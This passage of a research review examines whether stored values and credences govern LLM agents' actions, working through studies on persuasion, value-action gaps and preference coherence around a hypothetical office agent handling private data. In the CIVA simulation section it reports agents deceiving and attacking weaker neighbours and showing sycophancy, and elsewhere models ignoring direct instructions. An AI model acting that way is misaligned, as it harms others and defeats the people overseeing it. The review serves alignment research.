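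The experiment's main weakness is that the judge's mistakes count as failures by the agents. Atif and colleagues report only moderate agreement between the judge and human annotators, and they treat their percentages as approximate. Their three positions record which values an agent has but not how sure it is of them, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of credences.

### Arguing for a belief and giving it up

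Another experiment used prompts much closer to the format of a value node. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave agents "belief boxes", which are lists of statements, each rated for strength from 1 to 5. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

In one test by Bilgin and colleagues, a persuader tried to change a target agent's mind about cases in professional ethics, such as whether an insurance professional who sells someone a policy has engaged in bad-faith misconduct. The target's box contained the answer that had lost an earlier debate, at strength 5, and the persuader had to argue for the answer that had won. The persuader's own box contained the winning answer at strength 1 or 5, the losing answer at strength 1 or 5, or nothing. They ran five debates on each of 46 cases for each of these five arrangements. The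 target rated the strength of its belief after every round, and a lower average meant a more successful persuader.

All three models were more persuasive when their stored belief in the answer they were defending had a strength of 5 rather than 1. When the stored belief was in the opposite answer, a strength of 5 made Llama and GPT-4o-mini less persuasive than a strength of 1, but made Phi-4 slightly more persuasive. The results with no stored belief were harder to explain. Llama was more persuasive with a weak belief than with none, even when the weak belief contradicted its argument.

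This experiment did vary strength, but it used only two levels, so it can't show whether strengths of 3 and 4 would have had effects in between. A bigger problem is that the prompt also explained what each score meant. Strength 1 was described as "You take a position but do not strongly defend it", while an agent at strength 5 was to "passionately advocate" for its stance. A persuader that argued harder at 5 was therefore following that description, and the number alone might have had no effect.

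Bilgin and colleagues also say that the strength of a belief affects how much an agent resists opposing views. But every target in their debates started at strength 5, so they never tested whether an agent at 5 resists better than one at 2. That comparison matters more for the office agent, because it would show whether the agent is harder for the contractor to talk out of privacy at 0.9 than at 0.6.

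They did vary open-mindedness, across five levels. They showed an agent an argument against its position and asked whether it had changed its mind. Agents generally changed their minds more often at higher levels, although GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did so at the lowest two. Here too, the prompts indicated the expected answer. At the lowest level, they told agents to dismiss opposing arguments, and at the highest the prompt read "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance."

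In a test of peer pressure, one agent started with the better answer and debated one or more opponents who all defended the same worse answer. The topics were the ethics cases and 100 multiple-choice exam questions, each debated five times. Every agent had a belief strength of 5 and the highest level of open-mindedness. The table shows how often the lone agent changed its mind.

| Model | Exam, 1 opponent | Exam, 3 opponents | Ethics, 1 opponent | Ethics, 2 opponents | Ethics, 3 opponents | Ethics, 4 opponents |
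|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18% | 15% | 15% | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 15% | 35% | 31% | 41% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that group size matters, but the effect has no consistent direction. On exam questions, all three models changed their answers less often when facing three opponents than when facing one. On the ethics cases, Llama was also less likely to give way to four opponents than to one. Only Phi-4 became clearly more likely to give way to a larger group, and only on ethics. The choice of model mattered more than the number of opponents, which suggests that the same privacy node could be easy to change in one model and very hard to change in another.

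Agents mostly changed their answer after their rating of their belief had fallen to 1 or 2. This looks like a threshold rule, but the model produced both the rating and the answer from the same conversation, so the lower rating may not have caused the change. An experimenter would have to lower the rating directly and see whether the answer changes.

### Doing a task

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) told agents what the agents believed about a controversial claim, such as that people should take responsibility for their own online privacy. They then gave the agents unrelated web research, on topics such as how to help a friend quit smoking. In this experiment, they ran 250 trials each for agents who believed the claim, agents who disbelieved it, and agents who were neutral. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

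The prompt included the belief and an instruction to "act in a way that is consistent with this belief". Agents that disbelieved the claim got a matching instruction about their disbelief, and neutral agents got an instruction to carry on as normal.

Believers did less research than disbelievers or neutral agents. They averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 and 4.3, and opened 4.4 different pages, compared with 5.2 and 5.3. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though searches and pages are closely related measures. The number of different websites visited, which measures how widely the agents looked, hardly differed between the groups.

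This shows that a sentence about a belief can affect a task, but not that the agents acted on the belief, because no view about online privacy is a reason to search less about smoking. It is also puzzling that the disbelievers behaved like neutral agents when the believers didn't. Someone who disbelieves that people should look after their own privacy online probably believes that governments or companies should do it, so both groups had a definite opinion to act on. The difference between them may come from how the model responds to the words "You believe", whatever comes after them.

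An effect like this would be a fault in a value node. If adding "Protect users' private data" made the office agent check fewer sources for a market report, the value would have changed the agent's behaviour in a way unrelated to privacy.

Jeong and colleagues also tried giving agents a belief through persuasion. An agent stated its opinion, read a one-sentence argument for the opposite view, and had to commit to that view before starting its task. The researchers compared 750 of these trials with 150 that followed a neutral conversation and 150 with no conversation. After persuasion, agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites than after a neutral conversation.

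But the neutral conversation also had a large effect. Web research took 83 seconds on average with no conversation, 61 after a neutral one and 96 after persuasion. Compared with no conversation, persuasion added only about 15% to the time, and the number of websites was almost the same. In a coding task, agents took 21 seconds with no conversation, 25 after persuasion and 51 after a neutral conversation. The headline differences are therefore due in large part to the unusual behaviour of the agents in the neutral group.

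Whether the persuasion had worked also made little difference. In the 491 trials where the agent changed its stated opinion and stuck to it, it averaged 3.2 searches and 5.3 pages opened, compared with 3.0 and 5.2 in the other 259 trials. Combinations of persona and argument that changed more opinions didn't reliably produce larger changes in behaviour either. Something about the conversation affected how the agent did the task, but apparently it wasn't the agent's resulting opinion.

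In a smaller version, agents judged whether someone may cut the queue at a deli, for example to join a spouse who is already ordering. This judgment is closer to a moral value, and the agents who changed their minds made fewer searches than those who didn't (5.3 versus 7.2). But this version used only two scenarios and one research task. The agents' own responses also determined which group they were in, so something other than the change of mind may explain the difference in searches.

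The best evidence that an installed value can change relevant actions comes from CIVA, a simulated community in which agents can help or destroy each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the designers of the Context-Value-Action architecture, describe it in *Human Values Matter*. In the main experiment, 25 GPT-4o agents each choose one of three factories to work in each day. Workers share their factory's output equally, and a factory with too few workers produces little. An agent uses about one unit of resources a day, starts with enough for about a week, and disappears if it runs out. It can also give resources away or attack another agent. A successful attack removes the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

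For each of the ten values in Schwartz's theory, the researchers had GPT-4o generate one text for it and one against it. They gave every agent the same text and ran the community three times. The text for power began "You value power and control over resources, people, and outcomes." The text against benevolence began "You reject benevolence" and described indifference to other people's needs. The main outcome measure was the average population over the whole simulation, relative to the starting population.

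Communities without benevolence or security soon collapsed. Texts favouring power or stimulation kept the population low, while a text against tradition helped it grow. Conformity had little effect either way. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns with another model, Mistral Medium. Benevolence also helped communities of 100 agents.

None of these texts mention factories, gifts or attacks, so the agents had to work out what each value meant in their situation. One agent without benevolence picked a weaker neighbour, sent it messages that hid its intentions, and then attacked it. In a community with benevolence, an agent gave away some of its resources when asked. These actions had consequences inside the simulation, and they make sense given the values, unlike the reduced searching in the web research experiment.

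Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 label behaviours in the agents' logs. Betrayal had a correlation of 0.87 with the text for power and -0.87 with the text against it. But the text for power also went with more cooperation, perhaps because the agents formed alliances to gain power, and benevolence went with more sycophancy. A designer who installs a value therefore can't assume that it will produce only the behaviour its name suggests.

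Before running the communities, Zhang and colleagues used questionnaires to check that the texts worked. On one scored from 1 to 6, a text in favour of a value raised GPT-4o's score for it to 5.9 or more, and a text against it lowered the score to between 1.1 and 1.3. This was true of all ten values, including conformity, which had almost no effect on population. So a large change in what a model reports about its values needn't produce a large change in the outcome a designer cares about. The agents could still have acted on conformity in ways that left the population unchanged.

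The questionnaire scores also show that the texts produced only full acceptance or full rejection of a value. A text against a value also differs from a low credence in it. An office agent with a credence of 0.05 in its privacy value should give privacy very little weight, whereas an agent told to reject privacy might expose data on purpose.

CIVA did vary the share of agents who received a text, raising it from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, with three runs at each step. The population was generally larger with more benevolent agents and smaller with more power-seeking agents, sometimes changing suddenly between steps. The share at which these sudden changes occur is uncertain. For agents who reject benevolence, it is about 25% in the study's main text but about 50% in the appendix.

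The share of agents that hold a value differs from how strongly each agent holds it. If half the agents reject benevolence, each of them rejects it completely, and their attacks can kill the other half. A community in which every agent is half committed to benevolence might do much better or much worse. Promoting a value and rejecting it can also both harm the group. Texts in favor of power reduced the population, but rejecting power also made communities more fragile. It left the normal population about 11 agents above the level from which the community tends to collapse, down from 19.

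There is very little evidence on how action changes with the strength of a value. Jeong and colleagues and the CIVA researchers installed a belief or value, its opposite, or neither, without varying its strength. The Context-Value-Action test with the tired IT worker raised one value's score in steps, but never above the competing value's. So far, varying a value's strength has had its clearest effects on what agents say.

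### Are the agents only following instructions?

Most of the positive results could be explained by agents following instructions to act in character, which doesn't require them to hold any values. The prompts make this explanation plausible. Jeong and colleagues told agents to act consistently with a belief. In the belief-box study, the descriptions of strength include instructions on how hard to argue. Zhang and colleagues say they changed only the agents' values and added no instructions, but their text against benevolence describes an agent "focusing on your own advantage", which is close to an instruction about how to behave. They acknowledge that prompts like these produce temporary tendencies, not lasting changes to the model's own values.

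On this view, the experiments show that a model can play a character without having that character's values. Jeong and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the opinions their agents expressed were only surface agreement.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the model itself has acquired a value. It's less of a problem for a value node, because the value is stored in a file and usually influences the model as text in a prompt. If the office agent removes the addresses because its private state contains "Protect users' private data", the company has what it wanted, even if the model wouldn't care about privacy without that sentence. An employee who protects customer data only because the handbook requires it is still following the handbook, and acting on a stored value in the same way may be enough for that value to govern what the agent does.

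But a value in the office agent has to do more than make it follow a specific order. It has to apply to situations its wording doesn't describe, and change the agent's behaviour in ways that fit its content. The CIVA agents met this standard when they gave gifts or attacked in response to a general text about benevolence, but the agents that searched less after reading that they believed something about online privacy didn't.

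A stored value can also conflict with other instructions. The manager's "Send this file to the contractor today" is an instruction too, and if the privacy value is only one more instruction, the agent won't necessarily follow it over the manager's request. Models don't reliably follow even direct orders. In Jeong and colleagues' web research experiment, the task prompt required agents to use at least five different websites, but they used fewer than two on average. In the peer pressure test, the prompt for the highest level of open-mindedness instructed GPT-4o-mini to change its stance when it met an opposing argument, but it almost never did. The same prompt also instructed it to defend its beliefs, and it seems to have followed that instruction instead. Similarly, the Hanabi player overrode its planner's correct advice.

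A stored belief can also have some influence when an agent is instructed to argue against it. Two of the three models argued less persuasively for their assigned answer when their belief box strongly supported the opposite one. A stored privacy value might likewise make the office agent more careful with a file after the manager has told it to hurry, although a debate result is weak evidence for that.

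A model can follow "Protect users' private data" as an instruction, but a credence of 0.6 doesn't specify any particular action. Bilgin and colleagues dealt with this by writing a description of the behaviour that goes with each score. A designer could do the same for the office agent. At 0.6, the prompt might include "Remove personal details unless the data protection officer approves sending them", and at 0.9 it might allow no exceptions.

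This could work well, and people could read and check the descriptions. But the designer would have decided in advance how credence relates to action, and the number would only determine which description the model reads. If the agent became more careful at 0.9, the stricter description could be the reason. An experiment with these prompts would measure how well the model follows the descriptions. It would not show what the model would do if its private state contained only "Protect users' private data" and a different number.

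## Do the values a model states predict what it does?

An agent could write its own value nodes. The program might ask the model how strongly it accepts "Protect users' private data" and store the answer, perhaps 0.8, as the credence. This would save the designer some work, but the number is useful only if it helps predict whether the agent will remove the addresses from a file. Even when a designer writes the nodes, training has given the model tendencies that may compete with the stored values. Asking the model about its values would be an easy way to find those tendencies if its answers were reliable.

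The answers seem fairly stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions based on the World Values Survey to each of 106 models. A model's answers varied between runs but stayed close to a central position. The advanced models also resembled each other. Most models' answers were further from those of the most similar country than any two countries' answers were from each other. But if models all report much the same values, a company can't use those reports to predict which model will be most careful with its files.

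### Measuring the value-action gap

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, stated with the actions they chose. They tested 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as loyalty and social power, in each of 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. In one task, the model rated how much it agreed with the value in that setting. In a separate task, it chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. An LLM wrote all 14,784 actions.

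Each model's statement and choice disagreed in between 14% and 19% of the 7,392 pairs. The study's main measure, the alignment rate, makes the gap look much larger. It ranges from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. This rate is an F1 score, which ignores every pair in which the model accepts the value both times. If the model rejects the value both times in $d$ pairs, and its two answers disagree in $m$ pairs, then

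$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d+m}$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs a model accepts the value both times in 80, rejects it both times in 5, and gives conflicting answers in 15. Its answers match 85% of the time, but its score is only 10/25, or 0.4. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that models accept most values and that this lowers the scores. They estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

The share of matching pairs has the opposite problem, because a model that accepts most values will often give matching answers by chance. If it accepted 75% of values in each task independently, its answers would match in 62.5% of pairs. The actual figures were 81% to 86%, so the stated values predicted the choices to some extent, though less well than the raw percentages suggest.

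Each model's mismatches also ran mostly in one direction. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. A consistent bias like this makes a model's statements inaccurate, but someone who knew about the bias could still use them to predict what the model would do. For example, if an office agent always reported a privacy credence 0.2 too high, its designer could subtract 0.2.

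That correction would have to hold across situations, but the gap varied with the setting. GPT-4o-mini's alignment rate was 0.67 for scenarios in the United States and 0.47 for scenarios in the Philippines.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

A model might act on its values more reliably if it thought about them first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with written advice. Its test, VALDI, uses 4,941 requests for help with dilemmas. GPT-4o reworded the requests so that none named a value.

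For each request, the model first said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of written reasoning. A judge built from two versions of GPT-4.1 identified the values each reply expressed. The table shows how well the expressed values matched the stated ones in 500 of the scenarios. The score is the average F1 across the three stances, and random labels would score about 0.3.

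| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

All four models scored better than chance, but none scored close to 1, with or without reasoning. Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call the problem "pseudo-deliberation", meaning the model appears to reason from its values but its reply doesn't follow them.

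Rakshit and colleagues also looked at which values disappeared between GPT-4o's reasoning and its reply. The model often brought up power, achievement and stimulation while reasoning but left them out of the reply. It kept security and universalism more often. The researchers suggest that training to give safe and socially acceptable answers may suppress the more self-interested values. But the model may also have considered someone's ambition and decided that it shouldn't affect the advice, so a missing value doesn't always mean that the reasoning had no effect.

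The scoring also makes the gap look larger. If the judge finds no trace of a value in a reply, the reply counts as neutral on that value. A model that says it would encourage benevolence, security and self-direction therefore loses marks unless its reply visibly promotes all three, which a good short answer may not do.

Rakshit and colleagues then tried to repair the replies. One version of their system compared the values in a finished reply with the model's stated values, planned corrections and had a model rewrite the reply. Another corrected the reasoning and generated a new reply from it. With GPT-4o, rewriting the reply raised the score from 0.451 to 0.539 after one attempt and 0.577 after two. Correcting the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444 after two attempts.

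This comparison favours rewriting, because the system guided its rewrites with the same judge that the researchers used to score them, and kept a rewrite only if the judge's score didn't fall. A reply could therefore score higher by suiting the judge's habits. People who compared the replies without knowing which was which gave better evidence. Leaving out ties, they thought the rewritten reply matched the stated values better than the original in 68% of cases after one attempt and 65% after two. For corrected reasoning, the figures were 57% and 60%. These comparisons used only 60 scenarios, but they suggest that the improvement was partly real.

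For the office agent, this supports checking the outgoing file rather than relying on the agent's reasoning about privacy. The check would also be simpler than VALDI's, since a program can search for addresses without classifying the values the file expresses.

### Values in text and in agent tasks

Giving advice only requires writing text, but the office agent also has to work with files. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents in 394 simulated environments. Each of the 4,335 tasks sets two values against each other without naming them. For every task, the researchers prepared two example runs, one favouring each value, and a list of behaviours that distinguish the two runs. An LLM judge scored what the agent did against that list. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules and rewrote the faulty ones.

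Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The models' priorities differed considerably between the two formats. Whether an agent says it prefers privacy or speed may therefore be a poor predictor of which it will favour when it has to send a file.

However, the two formats also produce different kinds of evidence. A multiple-choice question records one answer, while the judge looks at a whole run, including what the agent paid attention to and how it interpreted the situation. This could explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that agent values and text values aren't identical, but their theorem establishes only that the two match in every case if and only if the text and agent settings produce behaviour in the same way. It doesn't show how large the difference is in practice.

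The 14 models tested as agents had similar priorities. Among 14 everyday values, privacy had the lowest average score, 3.6, compared with 7.5 for family loyalty, and it was one of the three lowest priorities for every model. Privacy in this inventory is probably closer to having time to oneself than to protecting customer data. But if models gave data protection a similarly low priority, the office agent's privacy node would have to outweigh that tendency.

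An agent's priorities also depended on its harness, the program around the model that manages its tools and context. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 6.0 to 3.3 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.2 to 7.7. When Dong and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the harness, the range of scores for a single value exceeded 1 point in 74% of cases.

They compare this with the differences between model families, which ranged from 0.33 to 1.25 points. But those are differences between averages over many values, and averages vary less than scores for single values. On authority alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.1 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.8. So the results show that what a model states in a plain chat window may not hold inside a particular harness, but they don't establish that the harness matters as much as the model.

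Dong and colleagues also tested whether written instructions could override a model's priorities. They gave each of three models a target ranking of five moral values, chosen to differ as much as possible from the model's own. Agents placed an average of 1.3 of the five values at the target rank when the ranking was in the prompt of a simple harness, compared with an average of 1 for a random ordering. The average rose to 3.7 when the ranking was in a "skill", a set of instructions built into a fuller harness.

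The second figure uses the best of three harnesses for each model, which overstates how well skills work. Scoring by exact rank can also miss partial success, since the prompt moved care from fifth to second in GPT-5.4 without putting any value at its target rank. Still, GPT-5.4 followed the entire target ranking when it had a skill in Codex. Where a value is stored can apparently determine whether it overrides a model's trained priorities.

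### Consistent choices with unreliable explanations

A model's choices might follow a pattern even if its statements predict them poorly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

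For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the choices gave to each attribute. If $p$ is the probability that the model chooses option A, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is how many levels better A is than B on attribute $f$, $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute, and $\beta_0$ measures any general preference for the option labelled A. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.5, efficacy 1.0, and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug) 0.6. Drug A is one level safer, one level less effective and two levels better for adherence. The contributions are 1.5, -1.0 and 1.2, for a total of 1.7. With no general preference for A, the model should choose it about 85% of the time, and safety should be the main reason.

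On 100 new problems, the estimated weights predicted 80% of the models' choices. But the models named the attribute with the largest contribution only 61% of the time. Reasoning before answering raised this figure in every theme for three of the four model families, but lowered it for Ministral. The models almost never named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the drug's packaging.

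Some of the mismatches mean little because the top two attributes contribute similar amounts. In the example, safety contributes 1.5 and adherence 1.2, so a model that named adherence wouldn't be far wrong. The named attribute differed from the inferred one 42% of the time when the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time when they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni then changed the prompts to find out which attribute affected the choice. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, removing the information about the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. Some choices would have changed anyway, because two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time when the researchers reordered the prompt and asked again. But the difference between the two attributes suggests that the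 pattern in a model's past choices is a better guide to what affects its decisions than its own explanation.

A designer could use the same method on the office agent. The designer could give it many files with different numbers of addresses and different deadlines, then estimate the weights from what it does instead of asking how much it cares about privacy. Those weights would be closer to the value's importance than to its credence, and they might not carry over from simple two-option problems to real work.

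### When stated probabilities do predict decisions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports a much closer match between models' statements and their decisions. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

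For each case, they asked a model 16 different questions. Three asked how likely the event was, including one that asked for a number. The other 13 asked for decisions that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision $j$,

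$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model says yes. The slope $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The point at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no depends on $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$.

In the most capable models, a single number, $z$, predicted the model's answers well, so the answers must have something in common. When the researchers estimated $z$ from some answers and used it to predict the others, they ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that all the other answers provided together.

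The decisions also followed instructions about when to act. If missing a case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, a model that minimizes expected loss should say yes whenever the probability is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent rules as a probability threshold, as losses for each kind of error and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in detail, came closest to the correct thresholds in all three formats. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities.

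However, a model's belief can change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in these probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. The office agent may therefore act on a different credence from the one it reported before starting work.

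These are all beliefs about facts. The results support asking a capable model how likely a file is to contain addresses and storing its answer, but they don't show that the model's credence in "Protect users' private data" would predict its actions equally well.

There are good reasons to expect a difference. In Smolin and Wilder's test, the probability and the decision concern the same event, and many of the prompts specify how bad each mistake would be. A question about privacy in general doesn't specify what counts as protecting privacy or how much delay that protection is worth, so two agents that both report 0.9 could treat the customer file differently.

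The studies also measure different things. VALDI and Shen and colleagues test whether a model's statements and actions agree. Smolin and Wilder test whether its statements help predict its actions, and their method can correct for a model that consistently acts too readily or too reluctantly. Freedman and Toni's results fall in between, because their models make predictable choices but don't reliably report the reasons. A model can therefore have consistent priorities and still give a misleading account of its values. The studies also use different models, and Smolin and Wilder's best results come from systems much newer than GPT-4o. Those systems' improvement on factual questions isn't evidence that their stated values predict their actions better, though they might.

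### Are a model's preferences coherent?

A value can steadily influence an agent's choices only if the agent's preferences fit together reasonably well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many choices between outcomes and checking whether a single utility function, with one score for each outcome, could explain what they chose. They report that it does so increasingly well as models become more capable, and they interpret this as the emergence of value systems. If they are right, a new value node would have to compete with an organized set of preferences.

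*Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers turned each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' work into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

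The researchers then compared every version with a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose the happiness over the alligator as the happiness increases. On average, the results met this condition only 59.5% of the time.

The office agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it agrees that protecting 100 addresses is better than protecting 10, but accepts an hour's delay to protect 10 and refuses the same delay to protect 100. It then prefers protecting 100 to protecting 10, protecting 10 to saving an hour, and saving an hour to protecting 100. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so no fixed importance for privacy can explain what the agent does.

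*Incoherent Values?* argues that the fault lies in the models' preferences, not in unclear ladders, because the same models ranked the ladders almost perfectly. This answers one objection well, but a drop in the rate of choosing an option can create a cycle only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses happiness over the alligator 90% of the time at one level and 80% at the next, the drop is odd, but the model still prefers happiness at both levels.

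Chance can also cause decreases. The published alligator example uses 20 trials at each level. If a model's true rates at two neighbouring levels were 50% and 55%, it would have nearly a one-in-three chance of showing fewer choices at the higher level. Each ladder has six such steps, so a model with coherent preferences could fail the test by chance.

These problems make 59.5% an unreliable estimate of how often models have cyclical preferences, but the differences between models are still informative. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and 80% in its two configurations. GPT-5.4 scored 41% and 59%, below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, so size alone doesn't explain coherence. Reasoning generally improved the scores, and a base version of GLM-4.5, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, scored 10%.

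The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because a utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still get some close comparisons wrong. The office agent, for example, could reliably protect a file of medical records but treat files with 10 and 100 addresses inconsistently.

### What a mismatch can show

Suppose the office agent reports a privacy credence of 0.8 and then sends the customer file unchanged. The value may not govern its actions, but the same result could have several other causes.

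The agent may have given privacy some weight but given another value more. If the contractor needs the file to warn customers about a dangerous product, an agent that cares about privacy might reasonably send it immediately. Every task in Agent-ValueBench contains a conflict between values, so an agent that fully serves one will usually neglect the other. To find out whether the neglected value affected the decision at all, a researcher would have to weaken the reason for serving the other value, for example by making the file less urgent, and see whether the agent then protects the addresses.

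The statement may also be too vague to contradict the action. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a model endorses loyalty and then chooses to criticize members of its religious group when it disagrees with them. They count this as a mismatch, but many loyal people criticize their friends. In another, a model rejects social power at work but chooses an action that includes delegating tasks and keeping a team to its deadlines. A manager could do both without valuing power much.

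Artificial scenarios add further doubt. Shen and colleagues made the models choose one of two actions, even if they would have preferred something in between. The actions were also written in the voice of a person living in the country concerned, such as "I make decisions for my family", so a model may choose what it expects such a person to do, which may differ from what it would do as an agent. And when people from those countries reviewed a sample of the actions, they judged only 88% correct. If the rest failed to express the intended value, faulty items could explain much of a mismatch rate of 14% to 19%.

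A judging model's mistakes also become part of the measured gap, as they did in Atif and colleagues' conversations. VALDI's judge agreed fairly well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the office agent, an experimenter can avoid this problem by checking whether the sent file contains addresses.

A mismatch between an agent's stated value and its action is stronger evidence that the value didn't govern the action when the value is specific, nothing important conflicts with it, and anyone can check the action. For example, if an agent says it would never send home addresses to a contractor, then knowingly sends them when it has plenty of time, it's hard to argue that the stated value governed what it did.

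Even when an agent's actions match the values it states, the match doesn't show that its stored values cause those actions. Training might separately produce a tendency to state that it values privacy and a tendency to remove addresses from what it sends. The statement would then predict the behaviour perfectly, but lowering the credence stored in the agent's private state from 0.8 to 0.2 might not change what it sends.

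## How can one test whether a stored value governs an agent's behaviour?

A value node governs an agent's behaviour if changing only the node changes what the agent does. The agent's actions must shift toward what the value favours, by an amount that depends on the credence. The effect must also hold across different wordings of the value and the situations it covers, without a direct instruction to comply.

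How much the actions should change depends on the agent's decision rule. If the office agent weighs credences by stakes, for example, its choice about the customer file should change only when its privacy credence crosses 0.36. An experimenter has to write down the expected pattern before the test. Wilder points out in an essay on "LLM psychology" that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so an experimenter who chose the predictions afterwards could make the theory fit any result.

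A node can also meet only part of the definition. The privacy sentence governs the action, but its credence doesn't, if the agent removes the addresses whenever that sentence is in its private state, however high or low the credence is.

The condition about instructions causes a practical problem, because "Protect users' private data" is itself worded as an instruction. A test should therefore also use the statement "Users' private data should be protected". If only the first wording affects the agent's behaviour, the agent is probably treating the node as an instruction.

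### Criteria for beliefs, applied to values

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask the related question of when a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, should count as a belief. They propose four criteria, which a pattern can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the pattern correctly marks sentences as true or false on subjects where the model should know the answer. This criterion doesn't apply to most values, because they have no agreed correct answers. It would apply if the privacy credence were the probability that a well-informed version of the designer would want the data protected, since an experimenter could then compare it with the designer's verdicts on test cases.

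A probe's accuracy can mislead even for facts. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

Coherence requires similar results for sentences with the same meaning, and degrees of belief that roughly obey the laws of probability. Part of this applies to stored values too, so an agent with a credence of 0.1 in "Users' private data should be protected" should act like one with a credence of 0.9 in its denial. But a coherent agent can still have values that conflict, such as privacy and speed.

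Uniformity means that the same pattern holds across subjects. If a value node is about privacy, the same credence should influence how the agent handles customer files, calendar entries and medical records, though the effect can be larger where more is at stake.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the pattern when it decides what to output, and it applies to values almost unchanged. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing it by altering the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They note that this is difficult for beliefs, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief differently. A value is easier to test because it indicates which actions should become more likely. It is also much easier to alter, because the experimenter only has to edit a number in a file.

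### Could a rational agent hold the reported belief?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's decisions are consistent with the probabilities it reports, without needing access to its activations. They ask the model how likely an event is and, in a separate conversation, ask it to make a decision that depends on the event. They then check whether any near-rational agent that believed the reported probabilities could make those decisions. Near-rational agents favour options with higher expected utility but can choose with some randomness, as in the logistic choice rule.

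The researchers don't need to know what the agent wants. They check two conditions that apply whatever its utilities are.

One testable assumption is that an agent's report contains all the information about an event that the agent uses in its decision. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 20 of them as ill and 80 as healthy. If the report is complete, about 30% of each group should have the disease. If instead half of the 20 and a quarter of the 80 have it, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

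The other condition is that a higher reported probability shifts the model's choices towards actions that are better when the event is real. If $q_a(p)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ after a report of $p$, and $d_a$ is how much better $a$ is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, then for any $p$ lower than $p'$,

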